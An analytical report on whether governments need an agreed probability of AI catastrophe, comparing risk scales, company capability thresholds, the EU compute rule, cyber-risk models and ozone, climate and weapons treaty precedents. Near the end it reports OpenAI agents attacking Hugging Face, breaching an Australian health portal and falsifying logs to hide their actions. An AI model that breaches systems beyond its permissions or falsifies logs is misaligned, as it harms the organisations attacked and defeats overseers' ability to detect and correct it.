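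Governments can't use robustness to decide whether to spread AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defending against a superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who misuse ordinary AI means spreading it. They add that a compromise probably wouldn't work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. They advise governments to be cautious in pursuing measures that spread AI, and to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it. For open models, their advice therefore amounts to a bet that AI will remain a normal technology, which is an estimate of the risk even without a number.

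They returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a response to the journalist Derek Thompson. He shares their view that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its unforeseen dangers compel governments to keep some products off the market. They concede that their argument about jobs doesn't apply to misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a new tool. They still prefer resilience, but admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. They warn that if governments don't invest, events will force them into measures that cost more and work less well.

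Stephen Downes, who disagreed with the essay, quotes its objections that extraordinary measures respond to "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government. The first objection has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A rule on how developers contain their own systems would now respond to something that has happened, and would apply to those responsible.

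Other proposals also avoid relying on a figure. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build the capacity to oversee AI before they know what they will need it for. It assumes only that there is a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. RAND, the American policy research organisation, argues that countries which lose the race to develop advanced AI could still come out ahead if they manage its risks better. That gives officials a reason to act even if they think p(doom) is zero.

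### Precaution

Precaution means restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. The Indian Express columnist calls for scepticism about Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, because no empirical method can produce such a figure, but thinks that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution". The columnist wants regulators to ask whether people can measure and audit a system's capabilities, withdraw its access and stop it. Regulators could test these things now, without a probability.

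A reader of AI as Normal Technology put the risk from AI at perhaps one in 10,000 but still defended precaution, using an example that he thought came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a reliable source told us that aliens would land in 20 years, we would prepare even though we had no reference class and no theory of what they would do. The example works well against anyone who thinks that ignorance is a reason to do nothing. But it assumes that the aliens are coming, and much of the disagreement is over whether superintelligent AI is coming.

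Narayanan and Kapoor reject precaution for AI. They draw on Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways to govern new technologies: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution both require governments to identify dangers before a product is in use, which is hard for AI. They think nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, would be impractical to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and would create single points of failure by concentrating AI in a few hands. Precaution also needs a limit, because governments can't guard against every imaginable danger. One reader argued that any choice of priorities reflects a judgment about likelihood. An official who restricts AI but ignores alien invasion has judged AI the more likely threat, and may have to defend that judgment.

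### Forecasts of nearer milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI's performance on realistic tasks, its effects on jobs or how much armies spend on it. Forecasters can find out within a few years whether they were right, so they can build a record that others can check. Hickman agrees that shorter-term questions can show whose picture of AI is more accurate, and thinks much of the value to policymakers of forecasting extinction comes from identifying the events that would precede it.

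Good milestones for AI forecasts are hard to define. In 2024 more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because doing well in an exam doesn't show that a system can do a job. They wrote that such a forecast would persuade them to make the safe arrival of human-level AI a global priority if "intelligence parity" meant what it seems to mean.

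Milestones would also settle little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants. The best questions they could find for 2030 would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them. Governments could still use milestones by agreeing in advance what they will do when AI reaches one, as space agencies did when they chose a 1% threshold for asteroid warnings. They would then need to agree on the response and on how to tell that the milestone had been reached, but not on the probability of extinction.

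## Attempts at a hazard scale or modelled estimate for AI

Space agencies could agree on a 1% threshold because astronomers already published a probability to compare with it. For AI, some researchers have tried to copy the Torino scale, and others have built models that calculate an expected loss from estimates of its components. AI companies and the European Union have adopted levels and thresholds that don't require a probability.

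### Copies of the Torino scale

In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study catastrophic risks, proposed a colour scale for all global risks. They summarise it in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*. The scale has six colours, from white to purple. A risk's probability over the next 100 years determines its colour. If the probability is unknown, a group of experts chooses the colour according to how much prevention the risk requires. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red, full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes yellow, and asteroids green.

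So the colours mean different things for asteroids and AI, because green for asteroids can rest on impact frequencies, while red for AI rests on a judgement about what people ought to do. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that this difference matters little because the right amount of prevention often hardly depends on the probability. That is plausible for a moderately expensive rule, but much less so for a long halt to AI development. Citing the red rating to justify strict measures would also be circular, since the experts would have chosen red because they thought strict measures were needed.

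Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, proposed "a Torino scale for AI" on the website Science 2.0 after signing a 2023 open letter that called for a moratorium on AI development. He listed seven threats, including job losses, AI-powered weapons and a superintelligence with goals hostile to humanity. For each, he judged the severity and the likelihood over ten years, thirty years and longer, and combined them as follows:

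| Severity | Meaning | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Effects limited to one region or field | 0 to 4, rising with likelihood |
| Medium | Major disruption of society or the environment | 4 to 8, rising with likelihood |
| High | A threat to humanity's existence | 9 if the likelihood is 0.01% or less, otherwise 10 |

Hostile superintelligence therefore gets a 9 or a 10 however unlikely it is. Of the well-known people whose probabilities appear in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, LeCun would rate it 9 and the rest would rate it 10. They could all accept Dorigo's rating, but only because it reflects almost none of their disagreement. Asteroids 10 kilometres wide would also rate 9 permanently, although they hit Earth extremely rarely. On the real Torino scale, they rate 0 until astronomers find one that might hit.

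Dorigo calls the likelihoods in his scale "totally arbitrary" and the severities debatable, and says the values can't justify decisions such as where to spend money. He hopes that disagreement over them will start a more disciplined discussion. He also points out that people use the Torino scale to decide which asteroids to track more carefully, and that an AI scale has no such clear use. Both AI scales rate whole classes of danger, whereas the Torino scale rates one asteroid at a time.

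In 2026, 272 experts came closer to the Torino design by estimating the probability of five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports their answers for two scenarios, business as usual and a world that takes cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and five of them more than 10%. The paired estimates are more useful to officials than a single p(doom), because the difference between them shows what the experts think precautions would achieve. But the probabilities are still judgements, and the catastrophic level also includes a collapse of democratic norms.

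### Capability levels and computing thresholds

AI companies mostly rate what a model can do. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, draw on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level sets the safeguards a model needs once it can do certain things, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

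OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical". Under its 2025 definitions, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

Companies define their levels differently. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta uses "CB1" for the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and "CB2" for the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Anthropic also has a CB-2 threshold, but its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 applies it to novel chemical or biological weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the Beam model's effect as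 "Limited" in four categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also has four categories, but it combines biological and chemical weapons and adds harmful manipulation.

None of these levels carries a probability of harm. "Critical" describes what Astra can do, but the danger also depends on how many attackers get access to those abilities, how many try to use them, and how well their targets defend themselves. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, which should reduce the risk a great deal without changing the level. Murray, Barrett and colleagues object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that such thresholds measure only the source of a risk. Without an estimate of the risk, a company can't show how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the reduction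 is enough.

The levels tie a finding to a response in advance, as space agencies' thresholds do. But the company usually writes the definition, runs most of the tests and decides the response, which makes the result less credible to outsiders.

The EU's AI Act uses a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Anyone with the training records can check the total, but computation only roughly indicates capability, which only roughly indicates risk. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of capability, a new model trained with 0.6 × 10^25 operations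 could match an older one that took 1.2 × 10^25, but only the older one would cross the threshold. Lawmakers did not derive the threshold from an estimate of harm, though the Commission can change it.

### Adapting the reactor method

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the method used in the Reactor Safety Study. Engineers can apply it to a power grid by dividing the grid into generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. Nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts this way, and the system may also fail in ways its designers never imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

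They therefore ask assessors for broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. The assessor multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If each is between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions for every estimate, which doesn't solve the problem of thin data but should avoid the Lewis Committee's complaint that nobody could trace a calculation through the reactor study.

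Other attempts don't include numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) diagrams the steps from hazard to harm for six dangers, including cyber attacks and sudden loss of control. The diagrams can help an official see where to intervene, but they don't show how likely any path is.

### A worked example: ransomware

The most detailed modelled estimates for AI concern cybercrime, which already leaves a record of losses. The research organisation SaferAI led a team that built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. As Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, each model uses the same formula:

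annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Their example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. It covers skilled groups of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The team first estimated how many such groups there would be without AI, starting from the number of affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with software rented from ransomware operators:

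| Step | Most likely | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Share that are skilled groups of about ten | One-third | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those that target firms of this size | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of those that both lock and steal files | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Share of those that break in through a software flaw | 29% | 32% | 32% |
| Resulting number of groups | About 10 | 1 | 40 |

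The fractions come from the team's assumptions and from security companies' reports, which often conflict. To get its low and high estimates, the team varied every fraction except the last but kept the 700 fixed. It reached 700 by assuming 150 affiliates for each of three large operators and 50 for each of five smaller ones, although it put the total number of operators at about 80. So the true range may extend beyond 40.

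The number of attempts is no more certain. One published count implied that each criminal made about 160,000 attempts a year, probably because it included automated scans of the internet. Murray and colleagues thought a group could realistically manage at most about 150 a year, given the labour an attack takes, while past records suggested 350. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

Ten groups making 200 attempts each gives 2,000 attempts a year. Multiplying the low estimates gives 75 and multiplying the high ones gives 20,000, but both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a fairer range is perhaps 150 to 10,000 (author's arithmetic). Estimating the annual loss also requires a chance of success and a cost per success. If one attempt in 20 succeeded and each success cost $1 million, the annual loss would be $100 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half,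 the loss would rise about fivefold.

To estimate AI's real effect, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if AI could solve particular test problems. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then estimated again. The team simulated thousands of combinations of these estimates to get a distribution of losses. To save effort, it did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This could hide a substantial effect. Five steps that each succeed 85% of the time all succeed only 44% of the time, so AI that made them certain would more than double the attacker's chances.

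Expert time was so scarce that the nine human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, the two methods' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together gave an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the language model.

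In the models, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would get in the attackers' way. Murray and colleagues found that the language model had also given narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the most costly outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent fall therefore came from the method.

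Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the comparisons can help defenders set priorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar position on reactors in 1979. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also found that experts' estimates differed widely, even though it asked only about the chance of creating working malware.

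### Biological misuse

Researchers have far less data on biological attacks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti, combines past cases, expert opinion and reference classes to turn test results into estimates of risk. Righetti estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. An official could compare a figure like this with the cost of a safeguard. But the result depends heavily on how many undergraduates with that ability would use it to kill people, which nobody can test in a trial.

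*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates the expected harm from each attempt to make a weapon using AI-written instructions. It breaks the instructions into steps and predicts each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar steps in a reference set. It then multiplies these chances together and by the casualties expected from past data on the weapon. The method doesn't estimate how many people will try, so it can't give an annual risk, but it could help a company compare two versions of a model.

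### RAND's assessment for the US government

None of these models existed when RAND assessed AI alongside other catastrophic risks for the US government. In 2022 Congress had ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks over the next 30 years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which it published in 2024, gives likelihoods "where feasible". Willis and colleagues, who wrote it, found this feasible for some hazards but not for others:

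| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 metres wide: every 100 years. About 3 kilometres: every 10 million years |
| Supervolcanoes | An eruption of the largest class about every 15,000 years |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C is likely; more than 4°C has a chance below 1% |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Pandemics | No figure, but natural pandemics will become more common |
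| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

Asteroids and supervolcanoes have geological records, but for AI, Willis and colleagues found little evidence and little rigorous modelling. They also noted that the likelihood depends on what people decide to do. The table has no figure for pandemics either, even though Fan and Marani had both published estimates by then, so its gaps partly reflect which estimates the RAND team was willing to endorse.

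Having a number did not determine whether governments could act on a hazard. RAND knew of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, but listed several measures for AI, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The lack of a number for AI may matter more for emergency planning. RAND advised governments to draw up plans for a hazard once adequate evidence supports the assessment. Its entry for AI under response and recovery reads "not applicable" because the ways a disaster might unfold were too uncertain.

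### How the attempts fare on the five tests

RAND produced no AI figure to test. The table applies the five tests of a defensible number to the others:

| Attempt | Stated method | Independent agreement | Rule for revising | Checkable outcome | Easy to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger's colours | Partly | Untested | No, for AI | No | Yes |
| Dorigo's scale | Yes, with arbitrary inputs | Likely, for existential threats | No | No | Yes |
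| Survey of 272 experts | Yes | Experts saw one another's answers | No | Partly, by 2030 | Yes |
| Companies' capability levels | Partly | Some outside testing | Yes, but companies can rewrite it | Capability only | Partly |
| EU computing threshold | Yes | Yes, with the training records | Yes, by law | Computation only | Yes |
| Risk assessment adapted from reactors | Yes | Untested | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
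| Cyber models | Yes | Poor | Yes, from new test scores | Partly, from annual losses | With difficulty |
| Biological models | Yes | Untested | Yes, from new test scores | Rarely | Partly |

The EU threshold of 10^25 does best, but it is not a risk estimate. An official can defend the number in court without being able to say how dangerous a model above it is.

Among the actual estimates, the cyber models have the best chance of becoming defensible, because police and security companies count attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reported losses don't change, the modellers will know they have to re-examine it. This check is limited because many victims conceal attacks and the models leave out any improvement in defences. Low reported losses could therefore mean that defenders had responded well, as with the Ebola projections.

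The models would also have to cover the dangers that most p(doom) figures refer to. Murray and colleagues intend their method to apply to loss of human control too, but they have tried it in detail only on cybercrime, where its main output is a sum of money per year.

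## Is an agreed number needed for intergovernmental action?

Nobody has yet produced an estimate of catastrophic AI risk that most experts accept. This matters much more if governments need an agreed number before they act together. An agreed number is one figure, or a narrow range, that the relevant experts and governments accept as the basis for decisions.

The claim that intergovernmental action on catastrophic risks depends on an agreed number could mean that such a number is necessary or that it is sufficient. A single counterexample would disprove either version. The claim could also mean only that an agreed number helps, because governments act sooner or more firmly when they have one. This version is much harder to test, because we can't observe what governments would have done in the 1980s with better ozone forecasts, and the few risks on which governments have acted differ in many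 other ways.

The answer also depends on what counts as action. Governments might be able to issue a non-binding declaration without an agreed number but still need one for a treaty that closes factories.

### Four jobs for a number

Numbers do several jobs in international politics, and governments don't have to agree on all of them:

| Job | What it takes | Must governments agree on it? |
|---|---|---|
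| Getting a risk onto the agenda | An alarming figure | No. Donors pledged more than the UN had asked for against bird flu after officials had argued in public about the death toll |
| Sizing a budget | An estimate of expected losses | Only roughly, since a wide range of estimates can justify the same spending |
| Triggering a procedure | A threshold and something to compare with it | Yes, though the threshold can be in words, as it is for health emergencies |
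| Sharing out obligations | A quantity that inspectors can count, and a baseline | Yes |

A probability of catastrophe can help with any of these except sharing out obligations. Space agencies use one as a trigger, issuing a warning when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth reaches 1%. But even if every government accepted that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, they would still not know how much computing power France or India should be allowed to use.

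### Ozone

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives their prediction as a loss of 7 to 13% over the next 100 years. The US National Academy of Sciences then published four estimates of its own:

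| Year of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The highest estimate of ozone depletion is at least four times the lowest. The estimates changed mainly because chemists measured reaction rates more accurately and found reactions missing from the models. Other governments noticed these changes. At about the time the American figure doubled, a British government study described such estimates as of doubtful significance (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*).

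In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information, but they couldn't agree on limits for CFCs. They mostly disagreed about who should cut what. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its manufacturers little because they had capacity to spare. The failure also fits the idea that a small number weakens the case for action, since the Academy's latest estimate was its lowest.

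Two months later, a British team under Joe Farman published measurements showing that about 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this, and the team had at first suspected its instruments. NASA's satellite data confirmed the hole that summer. In 1986 CFC manufacturers said they could make safe substitutes if the price was high enough, and DuPont, the largest of them, called for worldwide limits. In September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s.

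Governments therefore signed a binding treaty without an agreed forecast. The 40% was in a sense an agreed number, and the hole probably did more for the treaty than any of the Academy's reports. But the 40% was a measurement of seasonal loss over one continent, not a forecast of global ozone loss and the resulting cancers, which the treaty was meant to limit. The 50% cut did not come from a model either. American negotiators had opened with 95% and retreated under pressure from officials in Washington.

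The negotiators did need agreed numbers to share out the cuts. The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113. A country that used 100 tonnes of each in 1986 had a baseline of 180 weighted tonnes and had to cut this to 90, in any mix of the two. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait another ten years. The weights came from the same kind of model as the disputed forecasts, but a ratio between two chemicals is more reliable than a forecast of total ozone loss, because an error in the model's chemistry tends to affect both chemicals alike.

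Agreement on the science came largely after the treaty. The protocol requires its members to base later decisions on expert assessments, and the assessments of 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994 were used in successive revisions. In 1990 the members decided to phase out CFCs completely.

### Climate

When governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. To see how wide that range is, suppose a government wanted to keep long-run warming to 2 °C. If S is the warming from a doubling and C is the concentration in parts per million, then, counting carbon dioxide alone:

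warming = S × log2(C / 280)

The concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation was 280 parts per million. The limit is about 705 parts per million if S is 1.5 and about 381 if S is 4.5. In 1992 the concentration was about 356 and rising by roughly 1.5 a year. At that rate, it would reach the higher limit in more than 200 years and the lower one in about 17 (author's arithmetic).

Governments could sign despite this because the convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" interference with the climate, but doesn't name that level. Rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The convention also provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

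Governments agreed to binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, when the estimated warming from a doubling of CO2 still ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Rich countries promised to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified the protocol. The Senate's main objections, recorded in a 95 to 0 vote, were that developing countries would have no obligations and that the American economy would suffer, and a narrower range would not have resolved either.

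In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and try to limit it to 1.5 °C. At the time, the scientific range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide was again 1.5 to 4.5 °C, after a brief narrowing. Each country chooses its own contribution, so agreeing on the target did not settle how much each would cut. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) reports that 2024 was 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. It notes that one year above 1.5 °C is not a permanent breach, but judges current action insufficient.

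### Weapons

Governments agreed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 although nobody had calculated the chance of germ warfare. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The preamble gives a moral reason for this, that using such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

The Biological Weapons Convention clearly shows that governments can act together without an agreed number, although signing it required little of them. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The convention also has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing. Under a total ban, governments don't have to agree on quotas, but someone still has to check that they comply.

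Nuclear weapons are perhaps a better parallel for AI, since published estimates of the risk vary almost as much. Washington and Moscow still set up a hotline in 1963, and in 2010 they agreed to a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They could do this because they could count warheads and each feared the other's, whatever probability it put on war.

### The reply: a known mechanism and something to count

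People who think action on AI needs an agreed number can reply that the ozone and climate cases had a mechanism scientists agreed on and a quantity everyone could measure, and that AI lacks both.

Chemists knew that one chlorine atom from CFCs can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions that break down ozone leave the chlorine free to react again. Scientists had measured CFCs building up in the air, and companies knew how many tonnes they sold. The evidence on carbon dioxide was similar. Governments therefore disagreed about how much damage to expect from these gases, whereas AI experts disagree about whether a loss of control would happen at all.

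One explanation for the ozone agreement is that governments had a known mechanism and a countable quantity to work with. This is a good explanation, but it slightly overstates how settled the science was. Scientists hadn't settled the mechanism behind the Antarctic hole when the Montreal Protocol was signed, and by 1984 some calculations even suggested that total ozone might increase, according to Reason. And if a known mechanism and a countable quantity were enough for ozone, then governments didn't need an agreed probability, contrary to the original claim.

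AI does better on this revised test in some areas than others. Computing power can be counted, and the European Union already uses it as a threshold. How criminals use AI to attack a hospital's computers is also uncontroversial. How a superintelligent system would take control from people is much more contested, so governments will probably find it easier to agree on AI-assisted cyberattacks than on superintelligence.

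### Asteroids and sufficiency

Asteroids are the best test of whether a credible number is enough for governments to act together. Astronomers had a credible estimate of the risk by the early 1990s, but the two bodies that coordinate warnings and possible space missions were not set up until 2013 and 2014. A UN team had been working on the plan since 2001, so the idea predated the 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk, though the explosion may have led governments to act sooner.

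The two-decade delay doesn't prove that the numbers had little influence. One country can search the sky on everyone's behalf, and the United States had been doing so since 1998, so other governments had little reason to hurry. Limits on AI are different because one country's restraint achieves much less if its rivals carry on.

The commitments governments eventually made on asteroids were also modest, since no state has to pay for or launch a deflection mission. Supervolcanoes are a harsher test of whether a number leads governments to act. RAND could give a frequency for the largest eruptions, yet governments have set up no body like those for asteroids to prepare for them. They can't prevent an eruption, but they could plan for the failed harvests that would follow.

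An agreed number is neither necessary nor sufficient for intergovernmental action, but it may well help. The asteroid case suggests that it helps most with procedures, such as the 1% rule for warnings.

### What governments have agreed on AI

Governments have produced several texts and bodies on AI since 2023, none of which rests on an agreed probability of catastrophe:

| Text or body | What governments committed to | Binding? |
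|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joint research on the risks, and further summits | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work on thresholds for severe risks | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Regular scientific reports and talks | No |
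| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Talks, and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Keeping humans involved in military decisions | No, and unwritten |

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, recognising a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. A government could accept the word "potential" whether it thought the chance of such harm was 0.01% or 50%.

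Their main practical commitment, as Computer Weekly noted, was an international scientific report. Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024) produced the first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, with 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The experts had full control of the content. Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that they made no policy recommendations because governments had asked them not to.

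The report's contributors disagreed about how likely the extreme risks were, and the report said so. Newspapers focused on this disagreement, as in The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*. But recording it probably made a joint report possible. The contributors included Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI, and the chairman was Yoshua Bengio, whose own estimate is about 20%. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a later edition with the same chairman, takes the same approach. It describes expert opinion on losing control of AI as widely divided and gives no figure of its own. It also treats a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration by 2030 as plausible without ranking them.

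In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union came closest to asking for an agreed number. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be "severe" without safeguards, and to discuss proposals at the next summit, in Paris. China didn't join them. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Companies have continued to set their own thresholds.

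The Council of Europe's convention is the strongest evidence that governments can make binding law on AI without an agreed number. States that ratify it must assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban particular uses. But it mostly covers risks such as discrimination and unfair decisions, which courts already know how to handle. It leaves out national defence and doesn't limit how powerful a system anyone may build.

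### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, with some from the United States, China and Russia, and serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. A fuller report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

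The panel put numbers on many things, such as benchmark scores, computing power and the length of tasks that AI can complete, but it put none on catastrophe in its executive summary. It warned there that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has a scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

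That is easier to defend than a probability, and sceptics can hardly deny it. But it is weak, because it would also be true of a one-in-a-billion risk. Physicists couldn't absolutely guarantee that the Brookhaven collider was safe either. Such a statement doesn't help an official decide whether AI deserves more money than pandemics.

The panel explains why it can't wait for better numbers by describing an "evidence dilemma", which it takes from the International AI Safety Report 2026. Policymakers who act now must rely on thin evidence, but if they wait for good evidence, it may be too late. Governments had a milder version of this problem with ozone, where they could start with a 50% cut and tighten it as the assessments came in. That approach works only if the danger grows gradually and mistakes can be corrected. The panel notes that with AI, mistakes can't always be reversed.

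The panel's members also listed questions they couldn't answer with confidence, including how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The resolution that created the panel excludes military matters from its work, so it can't assess some of the uses of AI that worry governments most.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China announced their dialogue on 25 and 26 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts otherwise nearly match. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

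Neither announcement defined an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not specified what information each side would share or when the channel would open. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

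Experts disagree about where that threshold should be. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face in July would clearly have met Triolo's test but might not have met Chan's. VOA also reports that OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing, so a company might not know in time that it had an incident to report. Australia was not part of the arrangement when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal.

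For AI, the necessary threshold is a definition of an incident, not a probability. The rules for health emergencies are a closer model than the asteroid thresholds.

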